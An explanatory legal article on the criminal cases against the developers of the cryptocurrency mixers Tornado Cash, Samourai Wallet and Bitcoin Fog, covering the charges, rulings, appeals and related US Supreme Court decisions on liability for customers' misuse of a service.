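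Some critics have no stake in the cryptocurrency business. White, who regularly attacks the industry, acknowledged in *Privacy, human rights, and Tornado Cash* that the mixer had helped criminals launder billions, but wrote that she worried more about privacy than about crypto crime. Tuminelli and colleagues noted that paying for airport Wi-Fi with cryptocurrency can expose far more sensitive payments from years before. Bota Jardemalie, a human rights lawyer from Kazakhstan who received political asylum, said at the same conference that privacy tools let activists function under authoritarian governments.

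The judges replied that the founders had put maximum privacy ahead of property rights, the integrity of the financial system and the detection of crime. They noted that banks also keep customers' affairs private, but with safeguards. That is a fair answer for a shopper who doesn't want strangers to see her purchases, but it helps a dissident less, because a bank's safeguards depend on records that a hostile government might obtain.

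### The dispute over the tracing evidence

The defence has also attacked the evidence that the money in the charge was stolen and went through Tornado Cash. ForkLog's *Dutch court allows Tornado Cash developer to question Chainalysis* reports that, before the trial, the court let Pertsev send written questions to Chainalysis, an American company whose software traces cryptocurrency. His lawyer had complained that the Dutch investigators' explanations referred to things that do not exist on Ethereum.

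His lawyers returned to the subject at a preparatory appeal hearing in 2025. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025) relies on the account of Sjors Provoost, a Bitcoin programmer who attended. The defence said prosecutors had used news articles to prove that the hacks were crimes, and asked for convictions or statements from victims. It also said the sums at some addresses did not match the prosecutors' figures, and that the software had apparently grouped addresses to reach the right totals. It wanted access to the software to check this. The appeal court was due to decide on 2 October 2025, but no report of its decision has been found.

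The trial judges had ruled that prosecutors need not prove who committed the original theft, or when and where, so the demand for convictions seems unlikely to succeed. The mismatched sums could matter more. Ethereum's records are public, but the defence said it had received only a spreadsheet without the codes that identify individual transactions, which would make the tracing hard to repeat.

The defence also questioned how many thieves had used the founders' website. According to Provoost, the prosecutors' evidence came from one week's activity at a single relayer, which produced only 123 records. That hardly affects the trial court's reasoning, because the judges held the founders responsible for the pools however a thief reached them. It would matter if the appeal court rejected that view, because the website was the part the founders could still change. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Tornado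 Cash developer sentenced to more than five years imprisonment in the Netherlands* reports that prosecutors had argued the founders could have done more to keep known criminal wallets off the website.

### The appeal and the weight of the judgment

Pertsev appealed within two days, as a court spokesperson confirmed in The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024). In July 2024 the appeal court refused to release him. His lawyer said in DL News' *Tornado Cash dev Alexey Pertsev denied bail to appeal money laundering conviction* that Pertsev had no access to a computer or the internet to prepare his case. The court released him in early February 2025. By then he had spent about 17 months in custody, excluding house arrest, which would count towards the 64 months if the sentence stands.

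The appeal was still pending in early December 2026, and no hearing date was known. At the 2026 conference, the moderator said he hoped the hearing would be in 2027.

The conviction is not final while the appeal is pending. Dutch appeal courts can decide guilt and sentence afresh, and they sometimes uphold some convictions and overturn others. Omroep Brabant's *Klaas Otto opnieuw veroordeeld maar lijkt toch klaar met celstraf* reports on an unrelated laundering case in which the appeal court in The Hague again convicted the founder of a motorcycle club but acquitted him of influencing witnesses, for which he had earlier received six months. Either side in Pertsev's case can then appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court on points of law.

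Even if the judgment is upheld, it may persuade other courts but won't bind them, and its reasoning doesn't extend to all software developers. The judges noted that other people had contributed to the code, but they treated the three founders as the core of the project because they had also launched, managed and promoted it. The judgment leaves open whether a contributor who only wrote code could be guilty. The appeal court could clarify this by ruling on whether designing and launching an unstoppable mixer is enough for a conviction, or whether Pertsev's later work on it was essential.

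## The American prosecution of Roman Storm

Prosecutors in Manhattan relied on much the same facts as the Dutch prosecutors, but American law gave them no equivalent of conditional intent. They had to prove to a jury that Roman Storm had agreed with his co-founders to break particular laws. The jury convicted him on one of three charges, and the judge has not yet decided whether to let the conviction stand.

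The FBI and the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) arrested Storm in Washington state on 23 August 2023, the day the government unsealed an indictment against him and Roman Semenov. Semenov, a Russian national, was at large, according to the IRS's *Tornado Cash founders charged with money laundering and sanctions violations* (2023). DLA Piper's *Regulation by indictment* (2023) notes that the Treasury sanctioned Semenov and eight of his cryptocurrency addresses the same day. He was still wanted two years later, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), so Storm has faced the American case alone.

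### The three conspiracy counts

All three counts against Storm alleged a conspiracy. For each, prosecutors had to show that he joined an agreement to do what a particular statute forbids, with the state of mind that the statute requires, whether or not he had moved any stolen money himself.

| Count | What the founders allegedly agreed to do | Required state of mind | Maximum sentence | Jury's decision |
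|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Money laundering | Carry out transactions with the proceeds of serious crimes, such as hacking | Knowing that the money came from crime and that the transactions were meant to hide its source or owner | 20 years | Deadlocked |
| 2. Unlicensed money transmitting | Run a business that moves money for the public, including criminal money | Knowing that some of the money came from crime, or would promote it | 5 years | Guilty |
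| 3. Sanctions violations | Provide services to the Lazarus Group and deal in its blocked property | Wilfulness | 20 years | Deadlocked |

The laundering statute covers anyone who takes part in starting or finishing a transaction, so a person can launder money without ever holding it. But the government must prove that the person knew what the transaction was for.

The sanctions count rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the same law the Treasury had used against the mixer. Its criminal penalties apply only to people who break the rules wilfully. Prosecutors said that in April and May 2022 the founders knew the Lazarus Group was laundering the Ronin money through Tornado Cash, including money from a wallet the Treasury had specifically blocked.

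The money-transmitting count came under section 1960 of the federal criminal code. Raymond and Akbari (2025), in *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness*, explain that a business can break this law by operating without a required state licence, by failing to register with the Treasury bureau FinCEN, or by transmitting money that the defendant knows comes from crime or is intended for one. A company with every necessary licence could therefore still commit the offence by knowingly moving stolen money. The indictment accused Storm of failing to register and of moving criminal money.

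### The judge's refusal to dismiss the case

Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to throw out the indictment before trial. A judge deciding such a request assumes the government can prove its allegations and asks whether they would amount to a crime. Failla refused on 26 September 2024. She read her reasons aloud on a conference call and said she did not plan to publish a written version. The most detailed public analysis is Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss*. It is openly partisan, and Coin Center had filed a brief supporting Storm.

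The main question was whether someone can transmit money without ever controlling it. Storm's lawyers argued that this was impossible and that the statute therefore did not cover a non-custodial mixer. Failla read the statute as not requiring control.

Coin Center replied that she had interpreted the wrong text. Money transmission had roughly four definitions, in the criminal code, the Bank Secrecy Act, FinCEN's regulations and FinCEN's guidance. The Bank Secrecy Act requires nobody to register until the Treasury writes regulations under it, so Coin Center argued that it was the regulations that made failing to register a crime. Coin Center considered the regulations ambiguous, and under the rule of lenity, American judges are supposed to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

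Coin Center also accused Failla of inconsistency. Congress has exempted "informational materials" from the President's sanctions powers, and Storm claimed that this exemption covered his software. The Treasury's regulations define the exempt materials more narrowly, in a way meant to exclude software. Failla followed the regulations on this point but the statute on money transmission, each time choosing the text that was worse for Storm. The complaint is fair for the failure-to-register charge but weaker for the charge of knowingly moving criminal money, which does not depend on FinCEN's regulations. Coin Center conceded that the latter charge might survive.

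Storm argued that publishing and maintaining code was protected speech. Failla relied on the ruling against Eric Corley, who had posted the DVD-copying program, and held that the indictment concerned what the code did. She described the alleged use of software to launder money and evade sanctions as "far from the expressive sort of coding that would merit First Amendment protection". *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement* (2024), a review by the law firm Fenwick, summarises her ruling as a rejection of the claim that Storm was merely a coder exercising his rights. She did not rule that anyone who posted the same source code for others to study would be committing a crime.

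Coin Center argues that the Corley decision is no longer good law, because in *Sorrell* the same appeals court and then the Supreme Court protected the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions without asking whether the data were functional. The argument may succeed on appeal. But Coin Center admits that neither court explicitly overruled Corley, and a trial judge in New York could hardly ignore the decision because of an inference. *Sorrell* was also about information that people bought to read, whereas the government objected to Tornado Cash because of the money that went through it.

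Storm had also argued that the law was too vague to warn him. According to the courtroom report *Tornado Cash Roman Storm Motions Denied So Trial Set for Dec 2* (Lee, 2024), Failla answered that Storm had notice because he had marketed the mixer as a way to conceal transactions. She also rejected his request for the government's communications with FinCEN and the sanctions office as too speculative.

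### How the licensing count changed before trial

On 7 April 2025 Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, sent prosecutors a memorandum called "Ending Regulation by Prosecution". He set a strict standard of wilfulness, which Galeotti later repeated, for charges of failing to obtain a licence or register in digital-asset cases. He did not mention the part of section 1960 about knowingly moving criminal money.

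Later that month, prosecutors in New Jersey agreed to drop an entire case that rested on failure to register with FinCEN. In Storm's case, prosecutors dropped only that theory. *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* (2025), by the law firm Steptoe, reports that their letter of 15 May kept the charge about criminal money. In the letter, they said that Blanche's office had reviewed the remaining charges and found them consistent with his memorandum. Steptoe thought that this clarified the department's priorities, though not the law. Raymond and Akbari, whose firm had filed a brief for Storm, doubted that the memorandum would greatly change which cases the department brought, because prosecutors had commonly used the criminal-money provision before.

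The change made the trial harder for the government in one respect. Failing to register could have been a fairly technical offence, but prosecutors now had to prove that Storm knew criminals' money was going through the mixer, and they had plenty of evidence that he did.

It also weakened Storm's best regulatory defence, which rested on guidance that FinCEN published in May 2019, three months before Tornado Cash launched. Under the guidance, someone who provided an anonymising service, by accepting money and passing it on in a way that hid its source, was a money transmitter, but someone who only supplied anonymising software was not. One factor in its discussion of wallets that need several keys was whether the company had "total independent control" over the money, which the founders never had.

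The guidance was less favourable to Storm on decentralized applications, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Under it, when such a program accepts and transmits value, the program, its owners or operators, or both could count as money transmitters. So although a lawyer could reasonably have told the founders that writing the pools did not require registration, a regulator could reasonably have asked whether they were operating an application through the website and the relayers.

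Once prosecutors dropped the registration theory, Storm could not win simply by showing that he had no duty to register. The guidance is still relevant because the criminal-money provision applies only to a "money transmitting business", and if Tornado Cash was just software, the founders had no such business to run. Failla's ruling on control made that argument difficult before her, but an appeals court could see it differently. The guidance may also help show that Storm thought he was acting lawfully.

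### The trial

The trial began on 14 July 2025 and lasted four weeks. According to Mayer Brown, the two sides agreed that Storm had not laundered money himself, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that some of its users were honest. They disagreed about whether he had willingly taken part in the crimes.

Prosecutors presented Storm as the operator of a business. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in Manhattan, the founders created the mixer's main features, paid for its infrastructure, promoted it, and took out more than $12 million in profit. The pools charged no fee, so the profit came through the TORN token. The government argued that criminal deposits helped Tornado Cash run and added to Storm's profits. On this theory, he had a motive to keep large thieves as customers, although honest deposits of the same size would have been just as profitable.

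The evidence that Storm knew about the thefts was strong. Victims of hacks had written to the founders asking for help, and the government said Storm personally knew of many occasions when criminals had used the mixer, involving more than $1 billion in total. He carried on after the FBI publicly attributed the Ronin theft to the Lazarus Group. Prosecutors also told the jury that he had embraced the mixer's reputation, and showed a picture of him in a T-shirt with a washing machine on it. The shirt was a joke, and it probably hurt him more than its value as evidence justified.

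Shakeeb Ahmed, a convicted hacker, came from a jail in West Virginia to testify. Lee (2026) reports in *After Tornado Cash Trial Roman Storm 59 page Motion for Acquittal* that Ahmed's sentence ended as time served about two weeks after the verdict. Jurors often discount witnesses who hope for leniency, but the government's case did not depend on Ahmed, because much of its evidence came from the founders' own messages and records.

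The defence cited the website's screening service, and the founders' discussions about how to block certain users, as evidence that Storm had tried to keep criminals out. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that the founders announced they were complying with sanctions while agreeing in private chats that the screening would be ineffective. If jurors accepted this, the screening was evidence that Storm understood the problem and had misled the public about it, but it helped him if they thought it was the best measure available for software he could no longer change.

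Storm did not testify. His lawyers said that most of the money in Tornado Cash had no link to crime and compared the mixer to a virtual private network, an encrypted messaging app and a hammer. The hammer is a poor comparison, because Storm helped run a website through which people used the mixer, while a hammer maker has no such role after the sale. An encrypted messaging app is closer, since its developers keep maintaining it and know that some users are criminals. But hiding the source of money is an element of laundering, while sending a private message is not an element of most crimes. The defence therefore needed jurors to believe that Storm was providing privacy to everybody and could not exclude thieves.

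### Why the jury convicted on one count

On 6 August, after nearly a week of deliberation, the jury found Storm guilty of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The law firm Willkie (2025), which examined the verdict form, confirms that the jurors deadlocked on the laundering and sanctions counts.

Jurors gave no reasons, but differences in what each charge required may explain the verdict. The count on which they convicted required the least proof of Storm's intent. It was enough that he had agreed to help run a business that moved money, knowing that some of the money was stolen. The undisputed facts already established much of this. To convict him of laundering, jurors also had to find that the founders' agreement covered transactions they knew were meant to hide the source of stolen money. The sanctions count required jurors to find that Storm knew he was acting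 unlawfully, and a juror who saw the screening service as a sincere attempt to comply would not have found that.

Even so, proof that Storm wrote code or should have been more careful would not have been enough to convict him. The government described the offence as "willfully conspiring", and conspiracy requires an agreement. The defence has since argued that there was no agreement to do anything criminal.

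Mayer Brown infers that the jury was unpersuaded by Storm's argument that he could not control who used the mixer. That is possible, but if the jury instructions followed Failla's earlier ruling, jurors could have agreed that he had no control and still have convicted him. They might also have compromised, with those who favoured acquittal giving way on the count with the lowest penalty.

Prosecutors asked Failla to jail Storm immediately because he might flee. She refused, and he remains free on $2 million bail. In remarks published by the DeFi Education Fund, which supports Storm, she said that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play" and that Storm had every incentive to stay and fight. She found the legal issues raised by the section 1960 count perhaps the most interesting. She made these remarks to explain why he was unlikely to flee, not to predict how she will rule.

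### The motion for acquittal

On 30 September 2025 Storm's lawyers asked Failla to acquit him on all three counts. Few such motions succeed, because the judge must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the government and ask whether any reasonable jury could convict. The government could appeal if Failla set aside the guilty verdict, since winning would restore the jury's decision without another trial. It could not appeal an acquittal on the counts on which the jury deadlocked, because the Constitution bars trying someone twice for the same offence.

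In the motion, Storm's lawyers accuse the government of presenting negligence as a crime. MEXC News' *Tornado Cash Co-founder Fights to Void Sole Conviction* quotes them as saying that the only evidence linking Storm to the criminals was that he knew they were using the mixer and did too little to stop them. "This is a negligence theory," they wrote. The DeFi Education Fund quotes another passage, in which they argue that failing to stop wrongdoing does not amount to agreeing to help with it.

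Prosecutors answered in November with a 105-page brief, and Failla heard both sides on 9 April 2026. She asked prosecutor Ben Arad whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said it was not. She then asked about merely maintaining it. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reports that he appeared to suggest that it was, while Crypto Valley Journal reports that he suggested it could be. Crypto Valley Journal also reports that Failla told him, "You were better off before you started talking." She warned both sides not to read too much into her questions.

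The difference between the two reports matters because maintaining a lawful program is ordinary work, but it would be a crime if the purpose were to keep criminals' money moving. If maintenance became a crime whenever criminals used the program, the developers of most email software would be guilty. The government also has a factual problem, because nobody could maintain the main pools after May 2020. Any later maintenance must have concerned the website, the relayer system or other optional parts, and prosecutors need to show that work on those parts advanced the unlawful business.

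Protos reports that another prosecutor's comment made the theory look broader still, by implying that anyone whose money was mixed with criminals' money through Tornado Cash might also be liable. Each deposit does make the others harder to trace. But a person who donates to Ukraine through the mixer does not intend to help the Lazarus Group, and may not know that its money is there. Patrick Wilson, a lawyer at the Solana Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, objected that under the government's approach lawful work could become illegitimate once enough criminals used a tool, without anyone saying how many is enough. The government's best reply is that the number of criminal users does not itself make the work a crime, but is evidence of what the developer knew, along with his messages and conduct.

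The question of whether Manhattan was a proper venue for the trial took up more of the hearing than free speech. The government pointed to a hacker, some investors and a hacked exchange's lawyer in New York, and to a cloud service that used a Manhattan bank. The defence answered that investors' funding was irrelevant, that the hacker had not used Tornado Cash for anything illegal, and that paying for a cloud service did not aid a criminal conspiracy. Storm could win on venue without any court deciding whether his work was criminal. An appeals court in Washington has already rejected a venue challenge in the Bitcoin Fog case, but its ruling does not bind Failla.

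Failla scheduled a retrial on the deadlocked counts for October 2026, provided that her ruling on the pending motion left any of them to be tried. In August she postponed it to 26 April 2027, with the motion still undecided, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). No ruling was known as of early December 2026.

### Three Supreme Court rulings on knowledge of misuse

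Three recent Supreme Court decisions support the defence's claim that failing to prevent a crime differs from helping with it. All three came in civil suits against companies that knew some of their customers were breaking the law.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that they had helped the group by knowingly letting it post and recruit on their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The platforms had treated the terrorists like any other users, and their algorithms had recommended the group's posts like any other content. The Court held that failing to remove the group did not amount to taking part in the attack, particularly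 since the companies had no legal duty to remove it.

Thomas said a supplier could still be guilty if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold something especially dangerous, and he cited the drug company in *Direct Sales* that had kept shipping morphine to a small-town doctor. When a person helps more actively, the help doesn't have to be tied as closely to a particular crime.

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) applied similar reasoning to gun makers. Mexico alleged that American manufacturers knowingly supplied dealers who sold to drug cartels, refused to impose controls on those dealers, and designed guns that appealed to the cartels. Justice Kagan's opinion for a unanimous Court relied on the federal criminal law on aiding and abetting, which makes the decision especially useful to a criminal defendant. She held that a company aids a crime only if it wants the crime to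 happen and acts to make it succeed. Knowing that some customers will misuse its products is not enough. Failing to impose controls seldom meets the test unless the company had a separate duty to act. The guns' design did not show the necessary intent either, because many law-abiding people liked the same features.

The most recent decision is *Cox v. Sony*, from March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers after receiving notices that those customers were pirating music, and in 2019 a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe, and that continuing to serve known infringers is not enough to show intent. A plaintiff can show intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement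 or that the service was tailored to it.

Storm's lawyers brought *Cox* to Failla's attention within days. According to Crypto Valley Journal, their central argument was that knowing about the misuse of software does not prove criminal intent. The parallels are close. Tornado Cash accepted thieves' deposits on the same terms as everyone else's, and much of the government's case was that Storm could have done more to keep thieves out, just as the gun makers could have done more to prevent the misuse of their guns.

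### The government's answer

Prosecutors replied on 7 April that *Cox* did not fit the case. They said Storm had deployed, maintained and updated the mixer and collected millions in fees while knowing hackers under sanctions were using it. The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026) reports that they also accused him of taking no meaningful steps to curb illicit use.

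The second accusation, that Storm failed to act, is vulnerable because inaction rarely creates liability without a duty to act after *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*. The indictment alleged that the law required the founders to run an anti-money-laundering programme, but that duty would apply only if Tornado Cash was a money transmitter under FinCEN's rules. The government had withdrawn the charge that would have required it to prove this. It can still use Storm's inaction as evidence of his intent, but not as the crime itself.

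The argument about his active role is better, but it also has limits. Cox maintained its network every day, took payment from people it knew to be pirates, and won its case, so maintenance and profit cannot be enough by themselves. The government has to rely on facts particular to this mixer. About a third of the Ether in the Dutch charge came from one theft, which the founders knew about before the money arrived. Twitter's connection with the Istanbul attack was much weaker. A mixer also hides where money came from, which is what a launderer needs. Prosecutors could call that a service tailored to laundering. Storm's lawyers would answer that it was tailored to privacy, and that the same feature attracts honest users, as the guns' features did.

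A more basic objection is that all three companies were sued for helping somebody else, whereas Storm was charged with conspiring with his co-founders to commit offences. Under section 1960, knowingly transmitting criminal money is itself the offence, so someone who runs the transmitting business can be guilty even if they are indifferent to the thief's goals.

This objection works only if the founders did the transmitting. If users moved their own money with software that the founders could not control, the founders supplied a tool, and the rulings on suppliers should apply. Much of the legal dispute is therefore about whether "transmitting" describes what Storm did. The defence argument from the Supreme Court cases is strongest against the laundering and sanctions counts, where prosecutors must show that he adopted a criminal purpose or knew he was breaking the law. It is weaker against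 the count on which the jury convicted him, as long as Failla's reading of money transmission is upheld.

### Justice Department policy and bills in Congress

Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti gave the speech in which he said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He also addressed the theory on which the jury had just convicted Storm. He said the department would not approve new charges under the criminal-money provision where software is truly decentralized and only automates transactions between users, and nobody else has custody and control of the users' assets.

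Crypto Valley Journal says this policy directly contradicts the continuing prosecution in New York, where the US attorney, Jay Clayton, asked for a retrial. Sixty-six organisations, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, have urged the Trump administration to drop the case. The two are in tension, since a developer who launched the same pools today could expect more lenient treatment. But the policy applied to new charges, and prosecutors can say that Tornado Cash was not truly decentralized because the founders ran a website and had a lot of influence over the relayer registry. The policy also would not protect anyone whose messages showed an intention to help criminals. Developers cannot rely on it for long, because a later administration could withdraw it and charge them for earlier conduct still within the limitation period.

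Only Congress can provide lasting protection. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which members of the House first introduced in 2018, would establish that developers who do not control customers' money are not money transmitters. The House included a version in the CLARITY Act, a larger bill on cryptocurrency markets, which it passed on 17 July 2025, three days after Storm's trial began. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced a separate version in January 2026. The Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act of November 2025 would amend section 1960 to cover only people who control other people's money. None of these bills had become law when Failla heard the acquittal motion in April 2026.

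The last of them would deal most directly with the count on which Storm was convicted. It would not protect developers from charges of laundering or violating sanctions, which do not depend on being a money transmitter. It would probably not help Storm either, because under a general federal rule, changing a criminal statute does not cancel liability for earlier conduct unless Congress says so.

### The Peraire-Bueno acquittal

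Another judge in the courthouse where Storm was tried has since ruled against prosecutors who applied an old criminal law to conduct on Ethereum. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who were accused of taking about $25 million in 12 seconds. They had been charged with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money. *MIT Brothers Beat 'First Of Its Kind' $25M Crypto Heist Case* (Villani, 2026) called the prosecution novel.

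The brothers' victims were automated trading programs, or bots. These bots watch the public queue of Ethereum transactions for large orders. When one appears, they buy the same token just before it, so that the order pushes up the price, and sell immediately afterwards. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* explains how the brothers turned this against them in April 2023:

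1. They placed eight bait transactions in the queue, and the bots prepared purchases around them.
2. The brothers ran a validator, one of the computers that take turns adding a block of transactions to the record. When its turn came, a relay, which passes proposed blocks to validators, offered it a block containing the bots' trades.
3. The validator signed the block's header, but with two important fields set to zero, so the block could never be valid. The relay did not check those fields and revealed the contents.
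4. The brothers then built their own block. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the tokens that the bots had just bought.

The bots were left with a loss of about $25 million, and the brothers' validator paid a penalty of about 1 ETH.

In November 2025 a jury could not agree on a verdict. Judge Clarke then ruled that the government had not proved a material false statement, which wire fraud requires. Putting a transaction in the public queue was not a promise to include it in a block. The two zeros were false, but they did not affect what the relay did because it never checked them. She described Ethereum as a trustless and highly adversarial environment with no terms of use, and stressed that she was judging whether the brothers' conduct was fraud, not whether it was moral.

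Her decision does not bind Failla, and it depended on an element that is absent from Storm's charges, since nobody accuses him of deceiving the mixer's users. But it is a recent example of a judge refusing to extend a statute to conduct it did not cover just because that conduct looked like theft. Storm's lawyers are similarly asking Failla to hold that running the website and relayer registry of a non-custodial mixer is not money transmission, even when the mixer's developer knows that thieves are using it. Clarke's ruling also shows that a judge can end such a case after a jury deadlocks, instead of leaving the question to a second jury.

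## Samourai Wallet and Bitcoin Fog, mixers run from a server

Pertsev and Storm could truthfully say that nobody was able to stop the main Tornado Cash pools. The people behind Samourai Wallet and Bitcoin Fog did not have this defence, because both mixers depended on servers that somebody had to keep running. Bitcoin Fog also held its users' money, which Samourai did not.

### How Samourai mixed coins it never held

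Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill started Samourai Wallet, a phone app for storing and sending bitcoin, in 2015. Rodriguez says in Reason's *Keonne Rodriguez on Bitcoin, Privacy, and Going to Prison* (2026) that he valued bitcoin as digital cash, and built the app when others began to treat it mainly as an investment. Users kept their own private keys, the secret codes needed to spend bitcoin.

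The app's mixing feature, Whirlpool, relied on the fact that a single Bitcoin transaction can take in money from several people and pay it out to several addresses. Suppose Alice and four strangers each want to mix 0.05 bitcoin:

1. Each person's app tells Samourai's server which coin it wants to mix. It also sends a sealed token, which the server signs without being able to read it.
2. Each app reconnects anonymously, unseals its token and gives the server a new address. The server recognises its own signature, so it knows the address belongs to one of the five, but not to which one.
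3. The server drafts a transaction that takes in the five coins and pays 0.05 bitcoin to each of the five new addresses.
4. Each app checks that its owner's new address is in the draft, then signs for its owner's coin only.
5. Once all five have signed, the server sends the transaction to the Bitcoin network.

An observer has a one in five chance of guessing which new address is Alice's. If each of the five coins then goes through another round with four new strangers' coins, her money could be at any of 25 addresses.

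The server could not take users' coins, because it had no keys and a transaction was invalid unless every participant signed it. But mixing still required that server or another like it. Tornado Cash users could deposit and withdraw at different times because the pool held their money in between. Whirlpool had no pool of that kind, so something had to find five people who were online at the same time and combine their coins. Users who did not run their own copy of the server software also relied on Samourai's servers to look up their balances, which let the company see their addresses.

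Samourai charged a fee for Whirlpool and for another feature, Ricochet, which sent a payment through several extra addresses before it reached the recipient. An exchange that checked only the last few steps would not see where the money came from.

### The charges and the founders' messages

On 24 April 2024, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment charging both founders with conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, two of the offences that Storm faced. Police arrested Hill in Portugal at the request of the United States. The authorities seized Samourai's servers in Iceland, and Whirlpool stopped. Users still had their keys and could move their coins with other software. The code was open source, and anonymous developers have since released a modified version of the app.

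Prosecutors said that more than $2 billion had passed through Whirlpool and Ricochet. They eventually traced about $237.8 million of it, at most 12 per cent, to crime.

The most damaging evidence was the founders' own words. According to prosecutors, when someone on Dread, a forum for users of illegal online markets, asked how to clean dirty bitcoin, Hill recommended Whirlpool. Rodriguez described mixing in a WhatsApp message as "money laundering for bitcoin". Material for investors listed "Dark/Grey Market participants" among the expected customers, and in 2022 the company used its Twitter account to welcome Russian oligarchs as new users.

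Some of these messages are stronger evidence than others. The oligarch post reads like a joke, and a "grey" market can include people whom banks refuse to serve for political reasons. Hill's reply on Dread is much harder to explain innocently, because he was recommending the product to someone who had just said the money was dirty.

### FinCEN's view that Samourai needed no licence

According to court filings from May 2025, prosecutors spoke by phone with two FinCEN staff members in August 2023, about six months before the indictment. A prosecutor's email about the call recorded the staff's view that Samourai's lack of custody over users' bitcoin would "strongly suggest" that it did not have to register. The staff added that they did not know what FinCEN's policy committee would decide. Reason overstates this when it reports that FinCEN told prosecutors in official correspondence that Samourai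 was not a money transmitting business because it never took custody.

The defence learned of the call only in April 2025 and accused prosecutors of hiding evidence that helped its case. Prosecutors replied that the two officials had given an informal personal opinion, which the prosecution had disclosed months before the trial. Even an informal opinion should have worried prosecutors, because it came from the agency that enforces the registration rules and agreed with the usual reading of FinCEN's 2019 guidance.

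But the opinion might not have cleared the founders. They did not know about the call while running Samourai, so they could not have relied on it, though they could have relied on the published guidance. The staff were also discussing the duty to register, whereas the founders eventually admitted to knowingly transmitting criminal money. Their best remaining argument was that arranging other people's transactions is not transmitting money. Judge Failla's ruling in Storm's case, that a transmitter need not control the money, made that argument less likely to succeed.

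### The guilty pleas and sentences

Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty on 30 July 2025, a week before the jury convicted Storm on one count. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service plead guilty* says the criminal money came from illegal online markets, hacks, a phishing scheme and frauds on decentralized finance projects. CryptoSlate's *Samourai Wallet founders plead guilty to unlicensed money transmission* reports that prosecutors dropped the laundering charge in return for the pleas.

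In November 2025 Judge Denise Cote sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison, the most the plea allowed, and Hill to four, and fined each man $250,000. She called Rodriguez's conduct "very serious, anti-social criminal behavior". The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* reports that she ordered them to forfeit the whole $237.8 million, but that the government accepted about $6.37 million, the fees Samourai had earned. The larger sum was users' money that the founders never had.

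President Trump told reporters in December 2025 that he would look at Rodriguez's case. Rodriguez went to prison a few days later. No report of a pardon or early release for either man had surfaced by early December 2026.

### What a guilty plea establishes

The two men's convictions are as valid as any that follow a trial. A federal judge must find that the facts support a guilty plea before accepting it. Both men told Cote that they had operated Samourai together from 2015 to 2024, and Bitcoin Magazine's *Samourai Wallet Developers Plead Guilty* reports that they admitted they kept running it after they knew criminal money was moving through it.

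The pleas do not establish the government's claim that Samourai was "designed and operated as a service for transmitting criminal proceeds", which comes from a press release quoted by the blogger Dissent (2025) in *Samourai CEO Keonne Rodriguez and Samourai CTO William Lonergan Hill Pled Guilty*. The founders reportedly admitted only to knowing that criminals used the app, which is much less than designing it for them. The pleas also do not show whether a jury would have convicted the founders of laundering.

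The pleas also leave open whether a server like Samourai's is a money transmitting business. Cote could accept them without ruling on that question because by then neither side disputed that Samourai was one. A later defendant who runs a similar server can still argue that it transmits nothing, and prosecutors cannot cite these convictions as a ruling against that argument.

Rodriguez still says he did nothing illegal. Two days before he was due in prison, he told Reason, "We thought we were on the right side of the law." Both his denial and his admission deserve some caution. He could hope for a pardon when he made the denial. When he made the admission, a trial could have exposed him to 25 years in prison, and the plea deal limited this to five.

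### Bitcoin Fog and the man convicted of running it

Bitcoin Fog, which ran from 2011 to 2021, was a custodial mixer. Users sent bitcoin to an address the service controlled, and it credited their accounts. When a user asked for a withdrawal, the service deducted a fee and, after a delay, paid the rest from other customers' coins. This design is simpler than a smart contract or a joint transaction, but users had to trust the operator not to keep their money or record who had paid whom.

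Bitcoin Fog therefore had coins of its own that the government could take. The Justice Department's *Jury Finds Russian-Swedish Operator of Bitcoin Fog Guilty* refers to a Bitcoin Fog wallet containing more than 1,300 bitcoin. The authorities could not have taken Samourai users' coins in this way, because the company did not hold them.

American agents arrested Roman Sterlingov, a citizen of Russia and Sweden, at Los Angeles airport in April 2021. In March 2024 a jury in Washington convicted him of conspiring to launder money, laundering money in a sting operation, operating an unlicensed money transmitting business, and transmitting money without a District of Columbia licence, according to the Justice Department's *Bitcoin Fog Operator Convicted of Money Laundering Conspiracy*. Prosecutors recommended 30 years in prison. The judge gave him twelve and a half years, according to the department's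 *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*.

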